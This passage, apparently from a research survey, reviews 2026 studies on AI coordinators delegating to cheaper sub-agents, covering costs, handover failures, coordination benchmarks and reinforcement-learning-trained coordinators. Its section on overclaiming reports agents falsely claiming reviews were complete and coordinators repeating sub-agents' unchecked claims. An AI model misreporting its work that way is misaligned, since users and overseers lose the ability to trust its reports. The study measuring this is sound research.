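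Paying for Qwen's tokens adds only 3 to 10 cents per task, so the coding savings don't depend on owning a GPU. The savings are smallest on SWE-bench Verified, which has the shortest tasks. Delegation also about doubled the median task time there, and raised it from 25 to 38 minutes on DeepSWE.

The two arrangements solved equal numbers of tasks, but the estimated difference between them is imprecise. A rough 95% interval for the difference in success rates extends 19 percentage points either way with 50 tasks, and about 9 points with all 175 coding tasks. These intervals are somewhat too wide because they ignore that both arrangements ran the same tasks, but a loss of a few points could still have gone unnoticed.

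### Delegating searches

For search questions, the coordinator can give a sub-agent a single job, such as checking whether any document confirms a candidate answer. The sub-agent sees the user's original question as well as the brief. It returns an answer with supporting quotations, their sources and its confidence. The harness searches each cited document for the quotation and reports to the coordinator whether it found an exact match.

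This check doesn't use a model, so it costs almost nothing. It catches invented quotations, but not real ones that don't support the answer. Gu and Lin didn't test the system without the check, so its contribution is unknown. They also tell the coordinator that high-confidence reports are usually right, which is risky because models tend to be overconfident.

Sol answered 663 of 694 questions correctly both with and without Qwen sub-agents, and the rough interval is only about 2 points either way. With the sub-agents, frontier cost fell from 9.1 cents per question to 3.7, which is 41% of the original. It was 63% of the original on the document collection where Sol could extract matching lines by itself, and between 25% and 31% on the others, where Sol would have had to open whole documents.

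Unlike the savings in the coding trials, these could disappear if someone has to pay for the sub-agents. Gu and Lin didn't price the sub-agents because their search logs lack the token counts needed. The sub-agents made an average of 194 model calls per question and saved 5.4 cents in frontier-model costs, so delegation saves money only if each call costs less than about $0.0003. Qwen's calls cost $0.0009 to $0.0012 each in the coding trials. Its search calls may be cheaper because it made them without extended reasoning, but they would have to cost less than a third as much as the coding calls. The search results therefore mainly apply to people who already have a suitable GPU.

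### Where the coding savings came from

In the coding trials, "Sol alone" was a team of expensive agents. Claude Code lets an agent start sub-agents by default, and Sol did this on 98% of DeepSWE tasks. The additional copies of Sol accounted for 53% of its cost. Gu and Lin didn't test Sol with sub-agents switched off, so the trial doesn't show how much a single Sol agent would have cost.

They did vary the instruction and the sub-agents' model separately on the 50 DeepSWE tasks:

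| Sub-agents' model | Solved without the instruction | Frontier cost | Solved with the instruction | Frontier cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 | 100% | 34 | 60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 55% | 29 | 33% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 22 | 51% | 30 | 34% |

The instruction cut the cost by 40% even when every agent ran on Sol. Switching that team's sub-agents to Qwen nearly halved the cost again, but the team solved five fewer tasks. A difference of five tasks out of 50 could be chance, and the frontier cost per solved task still fell from $1.86 to $1.21. Even so, the claim that delegating to a small model loses nothing is weaker against this baseline than against the default one.

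Gu and Lin attribute about three fifths of the total saving to the instruction and two fifths to the small model, but this split depends on which change is made first. Adding the instruction first saves 40 points, and switching to Qwen then saves another 27. In the opposite order, Qwen saves 45 points and the instruction 22. The instruction also eliminated nearly all of the 23 calls per task that Sol had been making to maintain a task list and message its sub-agents, a saving that has little to do with dividing up the work.

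The instruction mattered most with the weaker model, MiniCPM. Without it, using MiniCPM reduced the number of solved tasks from 29 to 22, and with it the number was 30. The instruction reserves code changes for the coordinator and also tells it that its sub-agents run on a small, fast model. Without that second part, Sol probably had no reason to treat MiniCPM differently from a copy of itself, so either omission could explain the seven lost tasks. Even with the instruction, MiniCPM edited source files in 9 of the 50 runs.

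A coordinator that already works efficiently has less to gain from delegating. Delegation saved much less with Claude Opus 5.5 as coordinator than with Sol. Opus with small sub-agents cost 69% as much as Opus alone and solved 38 tasks instead of 34. On its own, Opus needed only 18 turns per task, compared with 84 for Sol, because it studied the code before making changes, while Sol spent many turns editing and testing repeatedly. With delegation, the small model took over about 21 turns per task from Opus and about 94 from Sol.

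### Cheap planners and cheap implementers

Gu and Lin never tested a version in which the small model was supposed to write the code. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) varied which stage of the work the coordinator delegated. They used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent can run a program but can't see its source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests score the result from 0 to 1.

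The coordinator was GPT-5.6 Sol. Its sub-agents ran either on Sol or on GPT-5.6 Luna, whose input tokens cost a twentieth as much. Depending on its instructions, the coordinator used sub-agents only for planning (mostly exploring the original program), only for writing code, only for testing the result, or for all three. The table shows averages over three runs, with the coordinator working alongside its sub-agents. Costs are per task and include every agent.

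| Delegated work | Luna sub-agents: score | Cost | Sol sub-agents: score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.605 | $0.50 | 0.636 | $1.24 |
| Implementation | 0.563 | $0.45 | 0.593 | $0.84 |
| Verification | 0.581 | $0.48 | 0.591 | $1.15 |
| All three | 0.581 | $0.72 | 0.632 | $2.55 |

Sol alone scored 0.577 at $0.38 per task. Adding Luna planners raised the score by 2.8 points and the cost by 12 cents, or about a third. Adding Sol planners instead raised the score by 5.9 points and the cost by 86 cents, so Luna planners provided 47.5% of the gain for 13.9% of the added cost. When the coordinator waited for the Luna planners' reports instead of working alongside them, the score was almost the same, at 0.601, and the cost was only $0.40.

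The lone Sol in this comparison already had detailed instructions to plan, implement and then verify, which had raised its score from 0.521 to 0.577 and its cost from $0.24 to $0.38. One team of Sol and cheaper Luna sub-agents got practically the same score, 0.575, for $0.31, or 18% less. In that team, Sol had only brief instructions on how to delegate and waited for its sub-agents to report.

Adding Luna implementers lowered the score to 1.4 points below Sol's score alone and raised the cost by 7 cents. To find out why, Samway and colleagues fixed the number of sub-agents at between 2 and 16. Each extra planner added about seven runs of the original program, so the coordinator learned more about how it behaved, and the coordinator still wrote nearly all of the code. Extra implementers only divided the same plan into smaller pieces. Luna's share of code edits rose from 54% to 85%, which increased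 the amount of risky work in the break-even rule. Review didn't increase, because the coordinator still ran the original program only five or six times in its final checks.

Planners kept helping as the team grew. A team with sixteen Luna planners came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team that delegated all three stages, and cost 70% less than that team's $2.55, although Samway and colleagues ran the Luna team only once. Another all-Sol team delegated only planning and scored slightly higher for $1.24. The team with Luna planners was just under 40% cheaper than that one.

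Improving the coordinator raised scores more than improving the sub-agents. With Luna planners, the team scored 0.425 with Luna as coordinator, 0.516 with the mid-priced Terra and 0.605 with Sol. Terra with Luna planners scored below Sol alone. The coordinator also has to delegate often enough. With brief instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 started fewer than one sub-agent for every two tasks, and its teams did no better than it did alone.

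### When cheap agents can write the code

Cheap implementers did better in some programming trials. With Terra as the coordinator, Luna implementers raised the score slightly, from 0.471 to 0.482. On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents fill in missing parts of 16 Python libraries, implementation was the best single stage to delegate in eight of ten settings. Commit0 provides the file layout, empty functions and tests, so there is little left to plan or explore, and the functions are easy to divide between agents.

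It isn't clear how far the Commit0 result applies to cheap sub-agents, because Samway and colleagues don't say in their discussion which models did the work in those eight settings. The ten settings are probably the five combinations of coordinator and sub-agent used elsewhere in the paper, each with two ways of scheduling the work. If so, Luna worked under a stronger model in four of them, and implementation came out best in at least two of those four. The evidence is weak in any case, because each setting ran once and Sol already got a perfect score on 12 of the 16 tasks.

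*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) provides better evidence that a cheap model can write code from a good plan. Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed GPT-5 mini on 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite. Sonnet could read and write text but couldn't open the code. It asked GPT-5 mini to investigate, used GPT-5 mini's findings to write a plan with exact code changes where possible, and reviewed the result. GPT-5 mini could adapt the plan to what it found in the code on the first attempt, but had to follow Sonnet's corrections exactly on later attempts.

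| | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Sonnet directs GPT-5 mini | 62% |
| Sonnet alone | 60% |
| Sonnet only reviews GPT-5 mini's work | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 51% |

Liu chose this mix of freedom and strictness after testing alternatives on 50 of the 200 bugs, which could have inflated the 62%. On the other 150, the pair still did about as well as Sonnet alone, fixing 92 bugs to Sonnet's 91. Direction evidently helped more than review, but it had to come from a stronger model. When GPT-5 mini directed another copy of itself, the pair fixed 21 of 50 bugs, compared with 22 for GPT-5 mini alone. Liu estimates, from typical sessions rather than measurements, that directing used about 6,600 of Sonnet's tokens per bug, compared with 30,000 for Sonnet alone.

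Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, tested all 16 planner-executor combinations of four models on five kinds of work. They compared each mixed pair with an equally expensive baseline in which each of the two models planned and executed its own share of the tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.4 planning for the much cheaper MiniMax-M2.7 did 44 points better than the baseline. With the roles reversed, the pair did 8 points worse than the baseline. On questions about financial documents, mixing models made almost no difference, because all four were about equally good. Whether the better planner or the better executor mattered more depended on the kind of work.

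These results are easier to reconcile with Samway and colleagues' if "implementation" covers two different jobs. Fixing a bug usually takes a small change, and a strong model can specify most of it in advance. On ProgramBench, by contrast, the sub-agents wrote whole modules that the coordinator then had to fit together. Detailed plans also cost money, though. On the coding tasks in *Beyond Benchmarks*, delegating the implementation required more spending on the frontier model per success than having that model do it directly.

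The best sub-agent can also vary by task. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), with a $100 budget and GPT-5.5 as the advisor, GPT-5.4 mini did better than GPT-5.5 at rewriting the version-control program Git in another programming language. GPT-5.5 did better at speeding up a piece of low-level code.

### Information lost in the handover

A handover can fail even when the sub-agent is as capable as the coordinator. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues isolated this effect in *Lost in Delegation* (2026) by using the same model in both roles. They asked four models for simple facts, such as the publication years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. Some of the facts dated from before the models' training data ended, and others from after.

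In the delegated versions, only the sub-agents could search the web. The coordinator either had to delegate every item or could answer from memory when it thought it knew the answer. The table gives average accuracy over all models and types of fact.

| | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| One agent with web search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator may delegate | 0.74 | 0.64 |
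| Coordinator must delegate | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Delegation brought no consistent gain on older facts and lowered average accuracy by about 10 points on recent ones. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5's accuracy on recent economic growth fell from 0.89 to 0.35 when it had to delegate. The small model Qwen3-30B did better with forced delegation in six of eight tests.

One cause was that coordinators added details to the brief that the user hadn't given. With familiar books, these details were usually correct and could help, for example by naming the author. With recent books, they were often guesses. When asked about the 2026 novel *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 told its sub-agent to find the release year of a song with that title. The sub-agent answered 2015, which was correct for the song but wrong for the book. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified in its brief what kind of work a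 recent title was, it was right only 6% of the time.

A single agent can make the same bad guess in its first search, but it then sees the results and still has the user's question, whereas a sub-agent has only the brief. In another case, GPT-5's brief described a new novel as a film. The novel appeared in the search results three times, but the sub-agent kept looking for a film and eventually guessed 1913, which the coordinator gave as its answer.

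Coordinators also didn't see what had gone wrong during a search. A sub-agent might not report that a website had blocked it, and the coordinator would then send another sub-agent to the same site. When a page was blocked, single agents got 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. The affected items differed across the three setups, so the lost error messages may not explain the whole difference.

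Telling sub-agents to report blocked pages didn't reliably help. Under forced delegation, it raised GPT-5's accuracy on economic growth from 0.35 to 0.44 but lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 0.73 to 0.64. Coordinators also repeated work unnecessarily, sending out the same subtask again after 8.8% of correct answers on recent facts.

The limits on tool use may have put delegation at a disadvantage. For five books, the single agent could make ten searches in total and use most of them on the hardest title. Each sub-agent could make only two searches before reporting, and any replacement started over. The sub-agents had more searches in total, but they couldn't build on one another's results.

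### Why the trials disagree

The trial by Stojanovska and colleagues doesn't contradict Delegent's results on search, because the two systems differ in ways that affect the failures just described. Delegent's search sub-agents receive the user's question along with the brief, so they can notice when the brief is about the wrong thing. They return quotations and sources, and the coordinator can search the documents itself to check a doubtful point. In *Lost in Delegation*, the coordinator had no search tool and saw only the final answer, so it could only accept the answer, reject it from memory, or ask again. For example, gpt-oss-120b rejected the correct publication year of a book, 2016, because it remembered 2022.

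This suggests that a coordinator needs an independent way to check reports, especially on subjects it knows little about. The two trials also used different models, questions and document collections, so they don't establish this. A direct test would give Stojanovska and colleagues' coordinators a search tool, or pass the user's question to their sub-agents, and leave everything else unchanged.

Samway and colleagues also gave each sub-agent only its brief, yet their planners were useful. Their coordinator could run the original program to check what a planner had reported. It could also run its own finished program, so a wrong report was more likely to cause a visible error, whereas a wrong publication year doesn't cause one.

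The trials also measure different benefits. Gu and Lin try to get the same result for less money, Samway and colleagues mostly pay more for a better result, and Stojanovska and colleagues measure only accuracy. A handover that loses a few points of accuracy could still be worthwhile if the sub-agent costs a fiftieth as much, but *Lost in Delegation* doesn't use cheap sub-agents or compare costs, so it can't show whether the savings would justify the lost accuracy.

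### Delegating by kind of work

Delegent and the teams with cheap planners followed a fixed rule that sub-agents investigate and the coordinator writes the code. They did not estimate how hard each subtask was. Rules like this are easy to apply because the kind of work is usually obvious from the request. When Gu and Lin used Sol to sort 869 tasks into coding and search, it classified all of them correctly for about $0.0005 each. Telling an investigation from a code change is probably not much harder.

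The break-even rule helps explain why delegation can work here without estimates. An investigation costs little to check and wastes little money if it fails, so even a sub-agent that often fails is worth using. Gu and Lin's results with two small models fit this explanation. Alone, Qwen solved five of 30 DeepSWE tasks and MiniCPM solved none. As sub-agents, they led to almost the same results and savings, although MiniCPM needed more calls.

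Mistakes in code for a larger program are harder to find, and later work depends on that code. Estimates of difficulty should be more valuable there, but under the rule the coordinator never delegates that work. The successes show that a coordinator can save a lot without estimating difficulty if it delegates only work that is easy to check, but estimates could still be useful for other work.

The rule also relies on an estimate that small models are good enough at investigation but not at implementation. Trials like these test that estimate for a particular kind of task, and the results on Commit0 and SWE-bench Lite show that it can be wrong for other kinds. A company with a new type of work would have to run its own trial, but it could then apply the result to thousands of subtasks, which is much cheaper than making a new forecast for each one.

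No trial here compares a fixed rule with a good forecast for each subtask. The closest comparison is in *Lost in Delegation*, where coordinators with a fixed rule to delegate everything were 2 to 3 points more accurate than those that could choose, which answered 21% of items from memory. But the models that could choose were judging whether they knew a fact, not whether a sub-agent could find it. In Samway and colleagues' trial, Sol had brief instructions and decided for itself when to use Luna. The team scored 5 points higher than Sol alone with equally brief instructions, and cost 7 cents more. A coordinator's own choices can therefore be good enough to help, even if clearer rules improve on them.

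Forecasts might help with very short tasks, where delegating sometimes costs more than it saves. But the coordinator would have to predict that a task will be short before starting it, and the savings would be small because short tasks are already cheap.

The work that the rule reserves for the coordinator leaves more room for savings. With Qwen's help, Sol still cost $0.70 per DeepSWE task, and some of that went on code changes that a cheaper agent might have made correctly. Much of the rest went on planning and reading reports, which Sol would have to do anyway. Better estimates could therefore save only part of the $0.70, while the fixed rule and the small model had already saved $1.41.

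## How well models coordinate: benchmarks and trained coordinators

Researchers told most of the coordinators in the previous section what kind of work to delegate. Delegent's coordinator, for example, had no special training and followed a short instruction. On unfamiliar work, a coordinator has to decide for itself what to delegate, which sub-agent to use, and how to interpret the results. Several benchmarks from 2026 grade these decisions, and other researchers have trained models to make them.

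### Splitting, delegating and combining

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, put ten models in charge of teams on 400 tasks. The coordinator can't use tools or answer by itself, and the benchmark hides part of the material from it, so it has to delegate. For each sub-agent it writes a role and a brief, chooses the tools, and picks one of six cheap models, such as GPT-5 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. The eight kinds of task stress different parts of the job:

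- *Splitting*: downloading about eleven files from a simulated website full of drafts and duplicates, answering questions about more than 24 documents, and solving competition mathematics.
- *Delegating*: reviewing a scientific paper from several perspectives, tracing a software failure to its cause, and hunting for treasure. In the treasure hunt, the coordinator stays at its base on a mostly hidden map. It sends out fast scouts to find keys and open chests, and slow carriers to bring the chests back.
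- *Combining*: writing a long survey article from several papers, and filling in a table from web searches.

All ten coordinators could choose from the same six cheap models, but their average scores ranged from 25.2 for Qwen3-30B to 50.5 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5 mini, the best of the cheap models working alone, scored 24.4, so Qwen3-30B gained almost nothing from having a team. Its runs also often cost more than those of the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, which scored 40.6. Gao and colleagues suggest that weak coordinators repeat work and need more rounds of interaction.

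The benchmark doesn't test the stronger coordinators working alone, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 should have delegated at all. It does test Claude Haiku 4.5 alone, with as much money as its team had spent. Haiku scored 31.3 on the survey articles by itself and 40.5 with the team. The team also did better on the document questions and web searches, but not on software failures.

A separate model reads the record of each run and gives the coordinator three scores from 0 to 100, for splitting the task, delegating the parts, and combining the results. The splitting score is good if the parts match the task's real structure and the coordinator accounts for which parts depend on others. The delegating score is good if the roles are specific and don't overlap, the subtasks are concrete, and the choice of model fits the descriptions. For a good combining score, the coordinator has to wait for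 the relevant reports, compare them, settle disagreements by looking at the evidence, and change its plan when the evidence contradicts it.

Combining had the lowest scores, especially among weaker models. The judge's scores correlated fairly well with a human's (0.73 to 0.79), but that doesn't make the three scales comparable, and the judge may be stricter about combining. Combining also comes last, so gaps left by poor splitting can lower its score. The result still fits the failures in *Lost in Delegation*, where coordinators accepted wrong reports and rejected correct ones. The break-even rule for a single subtask has no term for combining several reports, so a coordinator that applies it to each part will delegate too much.

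### Learning about the sub-agents

SwarmBench gives the coordinator a short description of each cheap model, based on public information. Like an agent card, this description doesn't show how well the model does on the work at hand, so Gao and colleagues tried adding notes from earlier runs. A language model read the records of those runs and wrote general workflows for each kind of task, short practical tips, and a card for each sub-agent's model listing the subtasks it had done well or badly.

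With these notes, GPT-5.4's score rose from 10.0 to 16.4 on software failures, from 48.2 to 54.7 on survey articles, and from 38.7 to 41.6 on web searches, but hardly changed on the document questions. Removing the model cards lowered the average by 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the tips and 1.2 for the workflows. That ordering is weak evidence that knowledge of the sub-agents matters most, because repeated runs with two other coordinators typically varied by 0.7 to 1.6 points. Gao and colleagues took the notes from runs on SwarmBench itself and don't describe a separate set of test tasks, so some of the gain may come from notes about the test tasks themselves.

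The notes transferred better between coordinators than between kinds of task. Notes from GPT-5.4's runs helped four other coordinators in 14 of 16 tests. But when Haiku coordinated web searches, notes from the other three kinds of task lowered its score from 19.1 to between 11.4 and 18.5, while notes from web searches raised it to 23.6. A coordinator could therefore reuse another's capability profiles, but it should be careful about applying them to different kinds of task.

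### Delegating too often or too rarely

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, tested whether coordinators delegate at the right times. They used 166 office tasks, such as preparing a presentation from research papers, and marked 89 of them as needing sub-agents and 77 as not needing them. From these labels they calculate two error rates:

under-delegation rate = tasks that need sub-agents but where the coordinator uses none / all tasks that need them

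over-delegation rate = tasks that don't need sub-agents but where the coordinator uses some / all tasks that don't need them

The table below adds an AUROC calculated from the two rates as (2 − under-delegation rate − over-delegation rate)/2. This treats each decision to delegate as a yes-or-no forecast that the task needs sub-agents. The last two columns, calculated from Ding and colleagues' indices, compare delegation with the same model working alone. Both columns cover only tasks on which the model delegated, and the cost column covers only the ones it solved.

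| | Under-delegation | Over-delegation | AUROC | Success, relative to working alone | Cost, relative to working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 0.66 | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 0.63 | 1.03 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 0.63 | 1.02 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 0.62 | 1.19 | 1.6 |
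| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 0.61 | 1.05 | 2.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.6 |

The models differed widely in how often they delegated. MiniMax-M3 used sub-agents on 25 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 154. They differed much less in how well they chose when to delegate, and none chose well. Sol delegated about as often on tasks that didn't need it as on tasks that did. How often a model delegates is fairly easy to change. When Ding and colleagues offered DeepSeek-V4-Flash six specialists, such as a financial analyst and a report builder, instead of two general-purpose sub-agents, it delegated on 118 tasks instead of 49. But it didn't choose better, and its AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.63.

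All of this assumes that the labels are right. Ding and colleagues marked a task as needing sub-agents if parts of it could run in parallel, or if delegation would keep bulky reading out of the coordinator's context. They didn't consider price. To check the labels, they gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash their plan for each task. It succeeded about as often as it did alone and took about 13% fewer sequential steps, but it cost 3.2 times as much. A task labelled as needing sub-agents is therefore mainly one where they could save time. Each run is priced at one model's rates, so the sub-agents evidently ran on the same model as the coordinator. Cheaper sub-agents might have made the same plans worthwhile, but MS-Eval doesn't test that.

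MS-Eval's overall ranking depends on the labels too, because it multiplies a coordinator's results by how closely its delegation matched the annotated plan. Kimi K3 had the best results on success and cost but ranks fourth, because it often worked alone where the plan called for delegation. Someone choosing a coordinator would do better to look at the success and cost results directly.

Across eight models and 166 tasks, the coordinating setup solved 130 tasks that the same model had failed alone, and failed 124 that the model had solved alone. In more than half of those 124, a sub-agent failed and the coordinator passed the failure on. Ding and colleagues also counted 625 cases in which the coordinating setup was better in some way, such as being cheaper. In 305 of these, the coordinator did the whole task itself, so chance or the longer instructions must explain those gains, and presumably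 some of the others.

### How capable a coordinator has to be

Small models may be unable to coordinate at all. Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Effect*, ran six models in a harness that lets an agent start sub-agents and merge their results. They scored how fully each model completed its delegation tasks:

| Palmyra X6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 | GLM 5.1 | Gemini Flash 3.5 | Qwen 3.6 |
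|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Ali and colleagues judged only the top two models reliable enough to use. They recommend turning delegation off for weaker models, and sending requests that need sub-agents to a strong model even when the request looks simple.

Ali and colleagues disclose that they work for Writer, the company that makes both the harness and Palmyra X6, the model with the highest score. Its lead of 0.01 is too small to matter. The evaluation had only 22 tasks across nine areas, so each delegation score probably comes from only a few tasks. The gap between 0.86 and 0.42 is large enough to take seriously, but its cause isn't clear. If the sub-agents ran on the same model as the coordinator, a low score could come from poor briefs, poor work by the sub-agents or poor merging of their results.

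The harness also cut the average cost per task by 41% compared with Writer's previous one, but that isn't evidence for delegation. The new harness made many other changes, including better caching and shorter histories, and the old one had no sub-agents to compare with.

### Reports that overstate the work

Even a good coordinator depends on what its sub-agents report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) checked agents' reports against records of their tool calls. They asked twelve models to review collections of 100 to 519 files, for example to find security problems in a billing service. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review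 was complete, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap.

The agents could start sub-agents, but the instructions neither asked for this nor ruled it out. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 61 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5 in 44, and four open models in 45 to 74. Claude Opus 5 apparently never did. In a bug report cited by Smyth and colleagues, a user attributes this to a line in Claude Code's own instructions that tells Opus 5 not to start sub-agents unless asked. How often an agent delegates can therefore depend on its harness as well as its model.

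In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited sub-agents, with six Claude and GPT models and 600 runs in each condition. They had planted a few defects in each collection to test the reviews.

| | No sub-agents | Sub-agents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
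| Share of incomplete reviews that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Share of all reviews that were misleading | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation made the reviews much more thorough, which lowered the overall number of misleading reports. But when a review was incomplete, the coordinator was even less likely to disclose this in the final report. This may be because a sub-agent skipped a file but reported that it read everything, and the coordinator repeated the claim without detecting the error. Smyth and colleagues point out that Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on sub-agents' claims without checking them.

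They scored only the final reports to the user, not the sub-agents' reports to the coordinator. If sub-agents report in the same way, a statement like "I checked all the files and found nothing" is poor evidence that they checked them all. In the first experiment, reviews falsely described as complete missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for reviews in which the agent had opened every file. A coordinator can avoid relying on such statements, because the harness already records every tool call. Smyth and colleagues didn't use a model to work out which files an agent had opened. A harness could attach the same list to each sub-agent's report with almost no extra computation, much as Delegent attaches the result of its quotation check. The list would show which files the sub-agent opened, but not whether it understood them.

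### Training a coordinator by reinforcement learning

The benchmarks mostly test models that nobody trained to coordinate in these particular setups. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, gets a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to high scores. For a coordinator, the parts are:

- *State*: the user's request, plus everything the coordinator has done and every report it has received so far.
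- *Action*: the next subtask, the model that will do it, and the tool or method to use, or else a final answer.
- *Reward*: a score at the end of the task that combines success and cost.

In GRPO, a common training method, the coordinator attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's *advantage* is the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Nobody has to label how difficult a subtask is or which model should have done it.

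The reward determines how much the coordinator will pay for a better chance of success. In Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Uno-Orchestra*, a successful attempt earns

1 − α × cost

where the cost is on a scale from 0 to 1 and α is the weight on saving money. A failed attempt earns at most 0.1, for a plan in the right format. Suppose a coordinator can give a task to a strong agent or a cheap one. Ignoring the small reward for failed attempts, the average rewards are:

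| | Chance of success | Cost | Average reward, α = 0.1 | Average reward, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 90% | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Cheap agent | 80% | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Training favours the strong agent when α = 0.1 and the cheap one when α = 0.5. The preference switches at an α of about 0.16. Cui and colleagues used 0.1, so the most expensive option is worth choosing over a free one only if it raises the chance of success by more than a ninth, for example from 80% to 89%.

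Unlike the break-even rule, this reward ignores the cost of failed attempts. If no agent can solve a task, a $5 attempt earns no less than a five-cent one. Cui and colleagues designed it this way so that the coordinator couldn't collect rewards for being cheap and wrong. But the coordinator also doesn't learn to give up cheaply on hopeless tasks, which can be expensive because agents tend to keep trying.

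### A small coordinator for large models

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, as a coordinator. The trained model, Orchestrator-8B, can search the web, run code, and call other models, ranging from small mathematics specialists to GPT-5. It is cheaper than many of its sub-agents and gives the hardest parts of a task to stronger models, which reverses the usual direction of delegation. Because the coordinator is small, re-reading its context at every step also takes little compute.

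The reward is zero for a failed attempt and, for a successful one, a weighted sum of success, cost, time and how often the coordinator used each tool. Each quantity is scaled from 0 to 1 within the group of attempts. Su and colleagues varied the weights from task to task and described them in the prompt, so a user can ask for a cheap answer or a fast one without retraining the model.

The coordinator was tested on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions; FRAMES, which tests factual reasoning; and τ²-Bench. The costs are averages over HLE and FRAMES.

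| | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search and code, no other models | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2¢ |
| GPT-5 as coordinator | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8¢ |
| Qwen3-8B as coordinator, before training | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6¢ |
| Orchestrator-8B | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2¢ |

The models are from 2025, but the comparisons between rows are still useful. Training raised Qwen3-8B's scores by 6.5 to 7.9 points and cut its costs by two thirds. The trained model scored slightly higher than GPT-5 working alone, at less than a third of the cost.

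When GPT-5 could call other models, it gave most of the work to GPT-5 mini, which saved 41% of the cost but lowered its scores by 14 to 17 points. The untrained Qwen3-8B instead passed most of its work to GPT-5, which was expensive but fairly accurate. A weak coordinator can evidently do well if it has strong models to call. The weak coordinators in SwarmBench and in the trials by Samway and colleagues had only cheap ones. In the Samway trials, improving the coordinator mattered more than improving the sub-agents.

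### Learning when not to divide a task

ToolOrchestra's coordinator makes one call at a time. Uno-Orchestra, from 2026, writes a plan that can contain several subtasks and marks which ones depend on others. It assigns each subtask a model and a method, such as step-by-step reasoning, reading a document or running code. Independent subtasks run in parallel. The coordinator can also answer directly. Because one model writes both the plan and the assignments, training can improve them together.

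The coordinator is Qwen2.5-7B, and its nine sub-agents include Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The most expensive sub-agent costs over 100 times as much per token as the cheapest. The coordinator first learned to imitate 61,201 successful attempts by a stronger coordinator at tasks from 38 public datasets. It then trained with reinforcement learning on 2,976 questions that the stronger coordinator had failed. The table shows average accuracy on 13 benchmarks after each addition to the training.

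| | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.1% | $0.18 |
| Imitation | 61.3% | $0.17 |
| Reinforcement learning, one reward per attempt | 74.5% | $0.16 |
| Attempts that branch from a shared beginning | 76.0% | $0.17 |
| Separate credit for each turn | 77.0% | $0.10 |

Imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning produced most of the accuracy. The last step, which gives each turn in an attempt its own advantage instead of sharing one across all turns, produced most of the saving. Cui and colleagues think this step teaches the coordinator to drop calls that don't contribute to the result.

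The Uno-Orchestra paper compares its system with 22 others. The best of these, AgentOrchestra, averaged about 66% at $1.21 per question, so Uno-Orchestra was about 11 points more accurate at a twelfth of the cost. AOrchestra averaged about 63% at $0.99. However, AgentOrchestra was slightly ahead on the two benchmarks where agents fix real software bugs or answer research questions with tools. Uno-Orchestra's biggest leads were on competition mathematics and programming puzzles, which a strong model can answer by itself. Sending every question straight to Claude Opus 4.6 might also have done well on these, but the main comparison doesn't include a figure for this approach.

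Cui and colleagues also replaced the commercial sub-agents with mostly small open models. Uno-Orchestra still beat R2-Reasoner, another trained system, in all five subject areas. However, R2-Reasoner's cost per question is $0.3564 in both this test and the main comparison, so it may have used the weaker models in both. If so, Uno-Orchestra had better sub-agents in the main comparison.

### New models, prices and tools

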